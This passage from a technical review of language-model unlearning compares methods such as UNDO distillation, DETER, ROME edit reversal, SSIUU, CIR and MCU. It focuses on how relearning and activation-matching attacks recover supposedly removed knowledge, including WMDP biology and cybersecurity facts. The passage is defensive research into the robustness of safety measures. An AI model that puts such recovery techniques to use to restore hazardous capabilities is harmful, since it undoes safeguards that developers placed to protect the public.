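$$I(\theta_{\text{student}};Y)\le I(\text{teacher's outputs};Y)$$

by a standard result in information theory. A teacher whose outputs contain no trace of the answer therefore produces a student whose weights contain none, which is removal by Deeb and Roger's strict definition. Suppression in the teacher becomes removal in the student. The team's texts did include Korean documents, but the student learned to copy the teacher's predictions on them rather than to predict the Korean.

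The distilled students relearned more slowly than their teachers with all three methods and in both settings, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The result was weakest for RMU in arithmetic, where the teacher was also worse. That teacher got only 62% of addition and subtraction right and still got 6.8% of multiplication and division right, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the best teacher.

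Two of the teachers also help test whether it matters that an objective has a stopping point. Maximum-entropy unlearning (MaxEnt) has one, which is equal probability for every token in the vocabulary. It raised the loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, close to the 12.45 that equal probabilities would give for a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. GradDiff has no stopping point and raised the loss to 35.1. Both teachers relearned Korean quickly, so removing the stopping point is not enough to prevent quick relearning. The explanation must be where the objective pushes the model, as in the two-weight model.

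### UNDO

Distilling into random weights costs about as much computation as pretraining again. What it saves is labelling, since the team needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, by their count, instead of all of it. To reduce the computation as well, they started the student partway between the unlearned model and random weights. They call this method UNDO, for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. The student's starting weights are

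$$\theta_{\text{start}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta\,N$$

where $N$ is a set of random weights of the kind used to start training, β scales the noise, and α runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (nothing left of the old model). The student then copies the undamaged unlearned model until it has recovered at least 95% of that model's performance on the retain set, or has gone through the pretraining data once.

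Lee and Foote's team measured robustness as the share of the gap between plain unlearning and data filtering that UNDO closed. With $P$ for performance on the forget set after relearning,

$$\text{robustness}=\frac{P_{\text{UNDO}}-P_{\text{unlearning}}}{P_{\text{filtering}}-P_{\text{unlearning}}}$$

Robustness and the number of steps needed to repair the student both rose with α. An α of 0.2 made a visible difference for Korean, while arithmetic required about 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, while using 60–80% as much computation.

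The results were weaker on Gemma-2-2B, a released model with two billion weights, which the team unlearned on WMDP. UNDO did slow relearning of both the biology and the cybersecurity questions. But MMLU fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off between robustness and general ability. The team could afford only mild damage, with α at 0.25 and no noise. When they tried more, the model did not recover:

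| α | MMLU after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 0.55 |
| 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 |

The result in the last row is no better than guessing. The team attributes this to too little distillation, which seems likely. They used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of what Gemma-2-2B saw in pretraining. The small language model needed about 35% of its pretraining data to recover from an α of 0.6. For Gemma, that share would be 700 billion tokens, over 2,000 times what the team used. UNDO therefore remains untested on a large model at high α with enough distillation.

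### What the damage does

UNDO's results fit the distance explanation but don't isolate distance as the cause. With β at zero, the damage moves the weights by exactly α times their norm, or 25% of the norm for Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.1–0.2% for a typical TOFU update. UNDO also disrupts the network's structure and adds a lot of training, and any of these changes might be responsible for its results.

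The extra training alone can't be enough to erase the knowledge. The oracle-matching experiment was in effect UNDO with a perfect teacher and an α of zero. In arithmetic, it used much the same distillation schedule as UNDO, and the knowledge survived.

Moving the weights a long way isn't enough to erase knowledge either. Multiplying every weight by 0.75 moves a model by a quarter of its norm, but dividing by 0.75 restores the original weights, so the scaling itself removes no information. Any forgetting in the Gemma runs must have happened during the distillation that followed. The size of the noise also mattered much less than α in the team's tests on Korean, which suggests that randomness isn't essential.

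The damage plausibly works by making the outputs wrong, so that gradients again reach weights throughout the network, including dormant ones, and distillation rebuilds only what the teacher's outputs show. The rescaling trick described earlier, which doubles one matrix and halves the next, can move the weights just as far without changing any output. A student damaged that way would still match its teacher exactly, so the gradient of the KL divergence would be zero and distillation would leave all the hidden knowledge in place. Moving the weights far is therefore not enough to cause forgetting.

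### Comparisons at equal distance

Experiments that compare training objectives usually let the distance moved vary as well. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a method that trains against the model's internal representations to remove toxic language. The method moved the weights much further than DPO or NPO did, and the resulting model resisted relearning much better, as either explanation would predict.

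Chen and colleagues' TOFU results are the closest thing to a controlled comparison. NPO and RMU moved the weights about equally far, but relearning restored much more after RMU. So the objective matters at a fixed distance, but not in the way a simple version of the rival explanation predicts, because NPO's loss is computed on outputs and RMU's on activations. RMU trains activations at a single layer toward a fixed vector, a target it can reach, and doing so may leave the layers that hold the facts almost unchanged. Low extraction scores after unlearning did not indicate resistance to relearning either. With the largest forget set, RMU lowered the score to 0.056, slightly below the oracle's 0.060, and relearning then raised it by 0.64.

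The group compared two pruning methods that move the weights nearly the same distance. The comparison involves no training, so it can test the effect of which weights change but not the effect of what training rewards.

A cleaner experiment would be easy to run. After each training step, the experimenter could rescale the update to a chosen length $d$:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta_0+d\,\frac{\theta-\theta_0}{\|\theta-\theta_0\|}$$

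Training with several objectives at the same distance $d$, and with one objective at several values of $d$, would separate the two explanations. The runs would also need similar scores on the retain set, because a model whose general abilities are badly damaged can look as if it has robustly forgotten the target knowledge.

### Suppression during pretraining

If an output objective fails because of the state the network is in, the same objective might work better at another point in training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested this with medical knowledge, in models of up to about one billion weights pretrained from scratch. They first filtered out the most strongly medical documents, which made up 20% of the tokens. They estimate that this removed 99% of the medical documents. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most clearly medical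 of the removed documents, at three to five times the normal learning rate. The ascent steps add about 2% to the compute used for pretraining.

Resistance is the number of tokens of fine-tuning on PubMed, a collection of medical papers, that a model needs before its loss matches that of a model pretrained on unfiltered data. The table gives this number as a multiple of the result for filtering alone. Token filtering is a finer version of filtering that hides individual medical words. RMU is applied to the filtered model after pretraining, with as many medical tokens as DETER used.

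| Model size | Token filtering | RMU after pretraining | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113M | 1.26 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| 224M | 1.51 | 1.43 | 4.07 |
| 521M | 1.50 | 1.40 | 13.53 |
| 1,030M | 2.16 | 1.47 | 20.36 |

DETER is most usefully compared with gradient ascent after pretraining, which uses the same loss on the same documents. On the 521M model, gradient ascent after pretraining reached only 1.06 times the figure for filtering, while DETER reached 13.53 times. An objective that scores only outputs can therefore have a lasting effect if training applies it at the right time.

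DETER suppressed medicine much more deeply than gradient ascent after pretraining, raising the PubMed loss by 11.1 rather than 0.47. But deeper suppression doesn't reliably produce more resistance. In a side experiment on the 113M model, Glarou and Jaggi let ordinary training and suppression share the optimizer's running averages. This raised the PubMed loss by 11.0, compared with 0.47 when the averages were separate, yet both versions needed about 1.6 times as many tokens as filtering. The version with separate averages also did better, though on a smaller model, than gradient ascent after pretraining, which had raised the loss by the same amount.

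Starting suppression 60% of the way through pretraining gave more resistance than starting at the beginning (3.67 against 3.05 on the smallest model and 16.01 against 13.53 on the 521M model), so the benefit of timing doesn't come from stopping knowledge before it forms. Taking suppression steps more often from the beginning did not reproduce the higher resistance. Perhaps it comes from the ordinary training between suppression steps, which keeps rebuilding the network's useful abilities, much as distillation does in UNDO. That training would also keep the weights moving, and Glarou and Jaggi don't report weight distances, so DETER's results don't rule out a role for distance.

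The multiples also need care because their baseline is small. The filtered 1,030M model caught up after about 100,000 tokens, which is only two or three fine-tuning steps. DETER's model took about 51 steps, or 2.09 million tokens, but that is 0.01% of its pretraining data, so undoing DETER still takes little training. Matching the PubMed loss is also weak evidence of medical knowledge. When the filtered 521M model matched it, its loss on medical exam questions had not improved at all, so the model had probably just adapted to the style of the papers. DETER does withstand fine-tuning when measured on the exam questions, where its loss was still higher than the filtered model's after 13 times as much fine-tuning.

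DETER is weak evidence about erasure because filtering had already kept most of the medical knowledge out. Suppression without filtering also increased resistance on the 113M model, but it reduced general ability more. Surprisingly, DETER's models were harder to teach than filtered models, which had hardly seen any medicine. Missing knowledge can't explain that difference, but suppression may have damaged features that medical text depends on, which would fit with the models also getting worse at biology. A model can therefore relearn slowly because it has become hard to teach, so relearning more slowly than an oracle doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone.

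## Can a small, precisely aimed update remove knowledge?

In the 10,000-fact memory, a short update could erase a fact because we knew exactly what to subtract. One such update in a real language model would refute the impossibility claim. It would have to be short, remove something the model learned in pretraining and leave its other abilities intact. After relearning, the model should also do no better on the lost facts than an oracle would after the same training. Several groups have tried to aim their updates this precisely. (Forget-Retain Pruning also chooses where to change the weights, but it moved them far and only slowed relearning.)

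### Rewriting a fact in one layer

ROME makes one of the most narrowly aimed updates. It takes the key $k$ for a subject such as Marie Curie and changes an MLP's output matrix $W$ so that $k$ returns a new value $v^*$:

$$W'=W+\frac{(v^*-Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{k^\top C^{-1}k}$$

Here $C$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over ordinary text, and it steers the change away from directions common among other keys. Gradient descent finds a $v^*$ that makes the model give a new answer, for instance that Curie discovered krypton instead of radium. MEMIT spreads similar changes over several neighbouring layers and can edit many facts at once.

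The formula subtracts $Wk$, which is everything the matrix returned for that key. If the fact were stored only in that matrix, the old answer should be gone. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found in *One Mask to Rule Them All* that it usually survives. They trained a mask that sets selected weights in the edited matrix to zero, with the aim of making models prefer their old answers again. For ROME, they trained one mask per model on 3,000 separate edits of CounterFact statements and tested it on 1,700 others. For MEMIT, they used two batches of 1,000 edits.

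| Model and method | Weights set to zero in the edited layer | New edits reversed | Top prediction same as original model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ROME | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ROME | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MEMIT | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MEMIT | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

An edit counts as reversed if the model again assigns a higher probability to the old answer than to the new one. Without the mask, at most 7% of edits were reversed.

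The logic resembles Deeb and Roger's relearning test. The mask is learned from one set of facts and tested on another, so it can't contain the old answers. Both sets cover the same ten relations, so the mask might have learned which answers are common for certain kinds of question, but it still reversed 77% of ROME edits in GPT-2 XL on ten new relations. In Llama it reversed 59%, not far above the 50% that a model with no preference would reach.

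Before editing, GPT-2 XL gave the true answers an average probability of only 4.5%, so in many cases the mask restored the model's old behaviour rather than reliable recall of a fact.

Holmov and colleagues attribute the edits' success to overattention. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer adds about 35 times as much to the new answer's score as it normally adds to the old one's. Attention in later layers then carries this strong signal to the output, where it outweighs the old answer. The later MLPs contribute much as they did before. The mask removes the excess signal, and the model gives the old answer again. When the researchers made new ROME edits with the mask in place, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. However, they measured how much attention adds to the answer's score, which would also rise if attention were unchanged but copied a stronger signal.

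Either way, the result supports the redundancy premise. The edit overwrote one layer's output, and the old answer could still come from elsewhere in the model once the new signal weakened. Part of the old answer may also have survived in the edited matrix under slightly different keys, such as those for reworded questions. The result is much weaker evidence about premise 4, because ROME inserts a new answer in one place and isn't designed to erase other copies.

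These edits aren't especially short, either. Holmov and colleagues report an average length of 18.5 for ROME edits on GPT-2 XL and 3.9 on Llama 3.2 3B. The usual TOFU updates on a Llama of the same size averaged between 0.9 and 1.5, although they targeted 40 to 400 answers instead of one. The edits also varied in how much they damaged the model's predictions. On GPT-2 XL, a single ROME edit raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 17.8 to 44.5 on average, while a thousand MEMIT edits together raised it only to 17.9.

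### Neurons that work against the answer

Ordinary unlearning may also leave the old answer in place and add something to oppose it. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for this by estimating how much each neuron influences the probability of the right answer $y$ to a question $x$:

$$A_i=h_i\,\frac{\partial p_\theta(y\mid x)}{\partial h_i}$$

where $h_i$ is the neuron's activation. A neuron with positive influence supports the answer, and one with negative influence works against it. Erasing a fact should weaken the support. After most of the unlearning methods they tested on Llama 3.2 3B, the opposition had grown by more than the support had shrunk. They call the neurons responsible "spurious unlearning neurons". Most were in the parts of attention that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on.

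Their remedy, SSIUU, adds a penalty to GradDiff. At step $t$ it compares each influence with its value one step earlier:

$$L=L_{\text{GD}}+\lambda\sum_{i\in I^-}\left(A_i^{(t)}-A_i^{(t-1)}\right)^2$$

The sum includes only negative influences, which the method calculates for individual weights to save computation. This penalizes building up opposition and so pushes training toward weakening the support instead.

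The main test used FaithUn, a set of 664 questions about celebrities that the models already knew from pretraining. The forget set was 5% of them, or about 33 questions. Yang and colleagues retrained the unlearned models on 10% or 30% of the forget set and tested them on the rest.

| Accuracy after retraining | Llama 3.2 3B, 10% | Llama 3.2 3B, 30% | Qwen2.5-3B, 10% | Qwen2.5-3B, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
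| Gradient ascent | 68% | 73% | 53% | 67% |
| GradDiff | 48% | 55% | 28% | 43% |
| NPO | 18% | 19% | 23% | 48% |
| RMU | 53% | 76% | 42% | 47% |
| SSIUU | 15% | 14% | 5% | 29% |

Each question has three options, and the test included only questions the unlearned model had answered incorrectly, so every method started from zero. A model with no remaining knowledge would score zero if it repeated its wrong answers and about 33% if it guessed again at random. The high scores are therefore good evidence that knowledge survived, but scores below 33% don't show how much was removed. On Llama, the test can't distinguish SSIUU from NPO, and about 30 questions would be too few to measure a small difference anyway.

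SSIUU did little damage to accuracy on other celebrity questions, where Llama's fell from 89% to 85% and Qwen's rose slightly. Yang and colleagues also tested whether Llama's intermediate activations favoured the right answer over a random wrong one. After GradDiff, activations in some later layers favoured the right answer only about 20% of the time, so it could still be inferred from the model's preference for wrong answers. After SSIUU, they favoured it about half the time, which is close to chance. In terms of the 10,000-fact memory, GradDiff had subtracted too much and SSIUU roughly the right amount.

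Yang and colleagues repeated the relearning test on TOFU with 1% of its fictional authors. After SSIUU, the overlap between the model's answers and the forgotten ones was 18%, and retraining raised it to 32% or 38%. Retraining could have partly recovered the knowledge, or it could have restored only the style of the answers. Maini and colleagues' Llama-2-7B had an overlap of 36% before it had learned any TOFU facts. Training an oracle would have settled the question with little compute on this benchmark, but Yang and colleagues didn't train one.

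### Irreversible forgetting

Failure to recover can also mean that a model is broken. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, define forgetting as reversible or irreversible by comparing performance $E$ for the original weights θ₀, the unlearned weights θᵤ and the relearned weights θᵣ:

$$\text{reversible: } E(\theta_u)\ll E(\theta_r)\approx E(\theta_0),\qquad \text{irreversible: } E(\theta_u)\approx E(\theta_r)\ll E(\theta_0)$$

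They add that targeted erasure must limit the irreversible loss to the forget set. They found irreversible losses, but none that was limited to the forget set.

In one experiment, Yi-6B, a model with six billion weights, went through 100 successive requests to unlearn scientific abstracts and computer code. The original model predicted 78.9% of tokens correctly on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set. Gradient ascent at a learning rate of 0.000005 reduced these figures to 9.1% and 6.2%, but relearning restored them to 80.0% and 65.0%. At six times that learning rate, both fell to zero and relearning brought back only about 2%. With NPO at the higher rate, the model ended at 57.0% and 45.6%, so it again lost much of what it was supposed to keep. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern on mathematics. Its accuracy on school-level word problems fell from 80.1% and stayed near zero after the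 most aggressive unlearning runs.

The reversible cases are ambiguous for a different reason. To test relearning, Xu and colleagues often trained models on the forget set itself. Accuracy on that text sometimes rose above its original level, so at least part of the recovery was new learning, but we can't tell how much without an oracle.

### Leaving out what facts have in common

Sondej and Yang start from the overlap described earlier, in which unlearning the capital of France also disrupts the capital of Spain. The gradient $g$ and the activation $a$ that make up an ordinary update both contain much that is common to many facts. Their method, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), removes the common part before calculating the update:

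$$\Delta W=-\eta\sum_t (P_g\,g_t)(P_a\,a_t)^\top$$

Here $P_a$ removes the average activation and the directions in which activations vary most, and $P_g$ does the same for gradients. They chose 24 directions for activations and 36 for gradients. This is similar to how we spared a neighbouring fact in the simple memory, by subtracting only the part of a key that the neighbour didn't share.

Filtering whole directions also seems to work better than choosing individual weights. For the Paris example, Sondej and Yang divided the harm an update did to the Madrid fact by how well the update carried over to a reworded question about Paris. Blocking whole rows and columns of the matrix instead of single weights cut this ratio from 33% to 5%. Projecting out directions worked better still, as we would expect if superposition spreads each feature over many rows and columns.

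They paired the filter with a new objective. If $m$ is an MLP's output on forget text and $m_0$ its original output, the MLP-breaking loss for each token is

$$L=\frac{\max(0,\;m\cdot m_0)}{\text{average of }\|m_0\|^2}$$

Unlike gradient ascent and NPO, this loss has a stopping point, which it reaches when the new output is perpendicular to the old one. Sondej and Yang had also tried objectives that score only the model's final output. After training with the best of these, the model could no longer recall an answer but could still pick it out of four options.

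They applied the method to WMDP questions that Llama-3.1-8B could already answer, using three short sentences per question as the forget set. Training stopped as soon as the loss on Wikipedia text rose by 0.1%, and took less than three seconds of computation per fact. To try to recover the knowledge, they then fine-tuned the model for 100 passes on 80% of the facts and tested it on the other 20%. Compared with Circuit Breakers, the best older method, the drop in accuracy that remained was 80 times as large on biology and 30 times as large on cybersecurity. These multiples are large partly because Circuit Breakers achieved almost no lasting reduction.

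Sondej and Yang also propose that the damage unlearning does to the rest of the model predicts whether the forgotten knowledge can be recovered. In 50 runs, forgetting that happened before the loss on retained text had risen by 0.1% survived relearning, while later forgetting was usually temporary. They think this explains Deeb and Roger's results, because those experiments accepted up to 5% damage. The comparison isn't exact, since Deeb and Roger's limit applied to accuracy instead of loss. Sondej and Yang chose the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, as the highest at which the pattern held, so it needs testing on new models and facts.

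### Moving the change to minor components

Xiao and colleagues combined CIR with the change of loss mentioned earlier, which targets minor components because relearning restores the dominant ones fastest. They call it Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), and it removes the dominant part of each activation vector $h$ before scoring it:

$$P_\perp h=h-\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}(h\cdot v_k)\,v_k$$

The vector $v_0$ points along the average activation, and the other vectors are the directions in which activations vary most around that average. Unlike CIR, which filters the weight update, MCU changes the loss. Its version of the MLP-breaking loss compares $P_\perp m$ with $P_\perp m_0$, so changing the dominant components does not reduce the loss.

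The next table shows accuracy on held-back facts after the model relearned the others. All of these facts came from pretraining, and guessing scores about 25%. The last column gives the range of MMLU scores before relearning.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Biology | Cybersecurity | Years of events | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no unlearning | 64.0% | 57.6% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| RMU | 49.8% | 54.6% | 64.3% | 45.5–56.8% |
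| MLP-breaking loss | 58.8% | 55.8% | 51.5% | 58.7–61.8% |
| With CIR | 29.7% | 37.2% | 39.4% | 64.6–65.0% |
| With CIR and MCU | 26.4% | 31.6% | 30.9% | 63.8–64.7% |

Most of the improvement comes from CIR. With the two methods combined, the models kept about 4% of their original margin over guessing on biology, 20% on cybersecurity and 14% on years. The result for years stands out because Deeb and Roger found recovery rates of at least 88% for pretrained facts, including these, with older methods. Xiao and colleagues also tried the combination on Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B, and final accuracy on the two WMDP subjects was between 24% and 36%.

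A control experiment supports the focus on dominant components. When the researchers removed the same number of random directions from the loss, accuracy after relearning was 37.6% on cybersecurity and 29.7% on biology, almost the same as with CIR alone. MCU also did better among models that had forgotten equally well before relearning. But on cybersecurity, the MCU model took 208 training steps to reach that level of forgetting, compared with 96 for CIR alone, so its weights may also have moved further.

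The smaller differences are less certain. The held-back fifth of the biology set has only about 29 questions, and the results depended on how many components MCU removed. Accuracy after relearning was 36.7% when removing two components, which is worse than without MCU, and 24.3% when removing four. Sharpness-aware minimization, which trains a model so that small weight changes don't undo its forgetting, also improved on CIR. Combining the two lowered cybersecurity accuracy to 28.5%, further than MCU did.

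Xiao and colleagues then tested an attacker who had the original model and trained the unlearned one to reproduce its activations on 80% of the facts. After unlearning with gradient ascent, this attack restored accuracy on the remaining facts to 58.6% for cybersecurity and 64.7% for biology, compared with only 28.7% and 28.0% after unlearning with CIR and MCU. The attack isn't always stronger than ordinary relearning, which had restored slightly more cybersecurity knowledge from the CIR and MCU model.

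### Relearning other facts can miss hidden ones

These are the best results so far for pretrained facts, but the relearning test is less informative for these methods than for older ones. The test fine-tunes the model on some facts and checks whether others return, which reveals suppression that many facts share, such as a general tendency to answer hazardous questions wrongly. CIR and MCU are designed to avoid shared directions, so fine-tuning on other facts will barely affect the changes they make, whether those changes erased a fact or only hid it.

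In the simple memory, facts can resist recovery without having been erased. Suppose we hide every fact by adding its own wrong answer, $1.5\,u_jk_j^\top$. Restoring some of the facts involves their keys, which barely overlap with the other facts' keys, so the other facts stay hidden even though each still has a score of 1 in the memory. Xiao and colleagues' own analysis predicts slow recovery for any change along minor components, so slow recovery can't show that the change erased the facts.

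Some details do favour erasure. The MLP-breaking loss reduces the original output instead of training a competing answer. The models were also trained to forget using plain statements but lost accuracy on multiple-choice questions, so the forgetting carried over to another format. But ROME also removes the original output for a key, and the old answer survived elsewhere. Sondej and Yang found that targeting MLPs in layers 6 to 12 of Llama-3.1-8B worked best. The alternative paths that Hochman and colleagues found in the same model ended around layer 14 on average, so they often include layers that the loss doesn't target.

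An erased fact may also be recoverable through other languages. On a smaller Llama, Sondej and Yang measured how much the update for the English sentence about Paris overlapped with the updates for its translations. The overlap was 54% for German and 48% for Spanish, but only 16% for Russian and 4% for Portuguese. An update based on English text might therefore leave a fact almost intact in Portuguese.

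A better test would fine-tune the model on the unlearned events themselves, giving half of them their true years and the other half false years close to the true ones. If the weights held nothing about the true years, the model should learn both halves equally fast. Faster learning of the true years would show that some knowledge had survived. The false years would substitute for an oracle, which nobody has for these facts.

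### Traces that a probe can read

Reading the activations directly avoids having to choose what to relearn, but it is a narrower test. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, trained a linear probe to distinguish passages that a model had memorized, such as the opening of a software licence, from paraphrases it had not. They then tested the probe on a passage left out of its training. Success meant that memorized passages shared a recognisable trace.

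That trace often remained after a model stopped reciting what it had memorized. In a small transformer that had memorized nine invented secrets, MEMIT cut the probability of reciting them from 0.978 to 0.00008, but the probe remained 100% accurate. When Rupa and Andy instead trained the model to copy one that had never memorized the secrets, the probability fell to 0.00003, but the probe was still 92.2% accurate, compared with at most 66.1% on the model being copied. The copied model is a kind of oracle here, so the result agrees with the earlier finding that copying an oracle's outputs can leave knowledge behind.

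The trace isn't the passage itself, however. Removing the probe's direction from the activations at one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, made the probe's signal there collapse, but the model kept reciting the text. Each token became at most about 11% less probable. A version of Pythia-70M with random weights, which had memorized nothing, also produced a signal that was on average more than half as strong as the trained model's, so some of what the probe detects comes from differences in wording. Even a perfect probe of this kind would show only that a model had memorized a passage, which is much less information than the passage contains.

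Probe-geometry alignment tries to remove the trace by training against it. At each chosen layer it penalizes the difference between the activations for a memorized passage and those for its paraphrase, measured along the probe's direction $\hat w$:

$$\left(\hat w^\top\left(h_{\text{memorized}}-h_{\text{paraphrase}}\right)\right)^2$$

This made each token of the memorized text about 26 times less probable on Pythia-70M, while perplexity on other text rose from 191 to 216. A new probe at the last layer then got every label wrong. Reversing its answers makes it 100% accurate, so the trace had flipped and was as easy to read as before. The probe's score of 0% could be mistaken for successful removal because it is below the 50% expected from guessing.

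A second version also trained on activations averaged over the whole passage. It lowered a linear probe's score to 55% in one middle layer, but the best nonlinear classifier there still scored 79%, and a linear probe at the last layer scored 93%. Rupa and Andy show that an update can hide a trace from one probe while others still detect it. Their probe results are not evidence about how quickly the model would relearn the passages.

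### The nearest thing to a counterexample

No candidate meets every condition. CIR combined with MCU comes closest, because it acts on pretrained facts, preserves general ability and leaves accuracy near guessing after a demanding relearning test. But neither Sondej and Yang nor Xiao and colleagues reported how far the weights moved or compared the result with an oracle. A tiny rise in the loss on Wikipedia text means the model still predicts ordinary text well, but its weights could have moved far.

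An oracle matters even for interpreting the small amount of accuracy that relearning restored. Sondej and Yang found that some WMDP questions are easy to guess from their wording. Among the cybersecurity questions on which relearning raised accuracy, the right answer was the longest option 52% of the time, compared with 14% for the rest. Relearning could teach a model that lacks the knowledge to pick long answers, so the 31.6% on cybersecurity may reflect less surviving knowledge than it seems to. The years of events are harder to guess this way, so the dataset of years is a better place to look for a counterexample. Measuring the length of the update on that dataset and comparing how fast the model learns true and false years would test both missing conditions.
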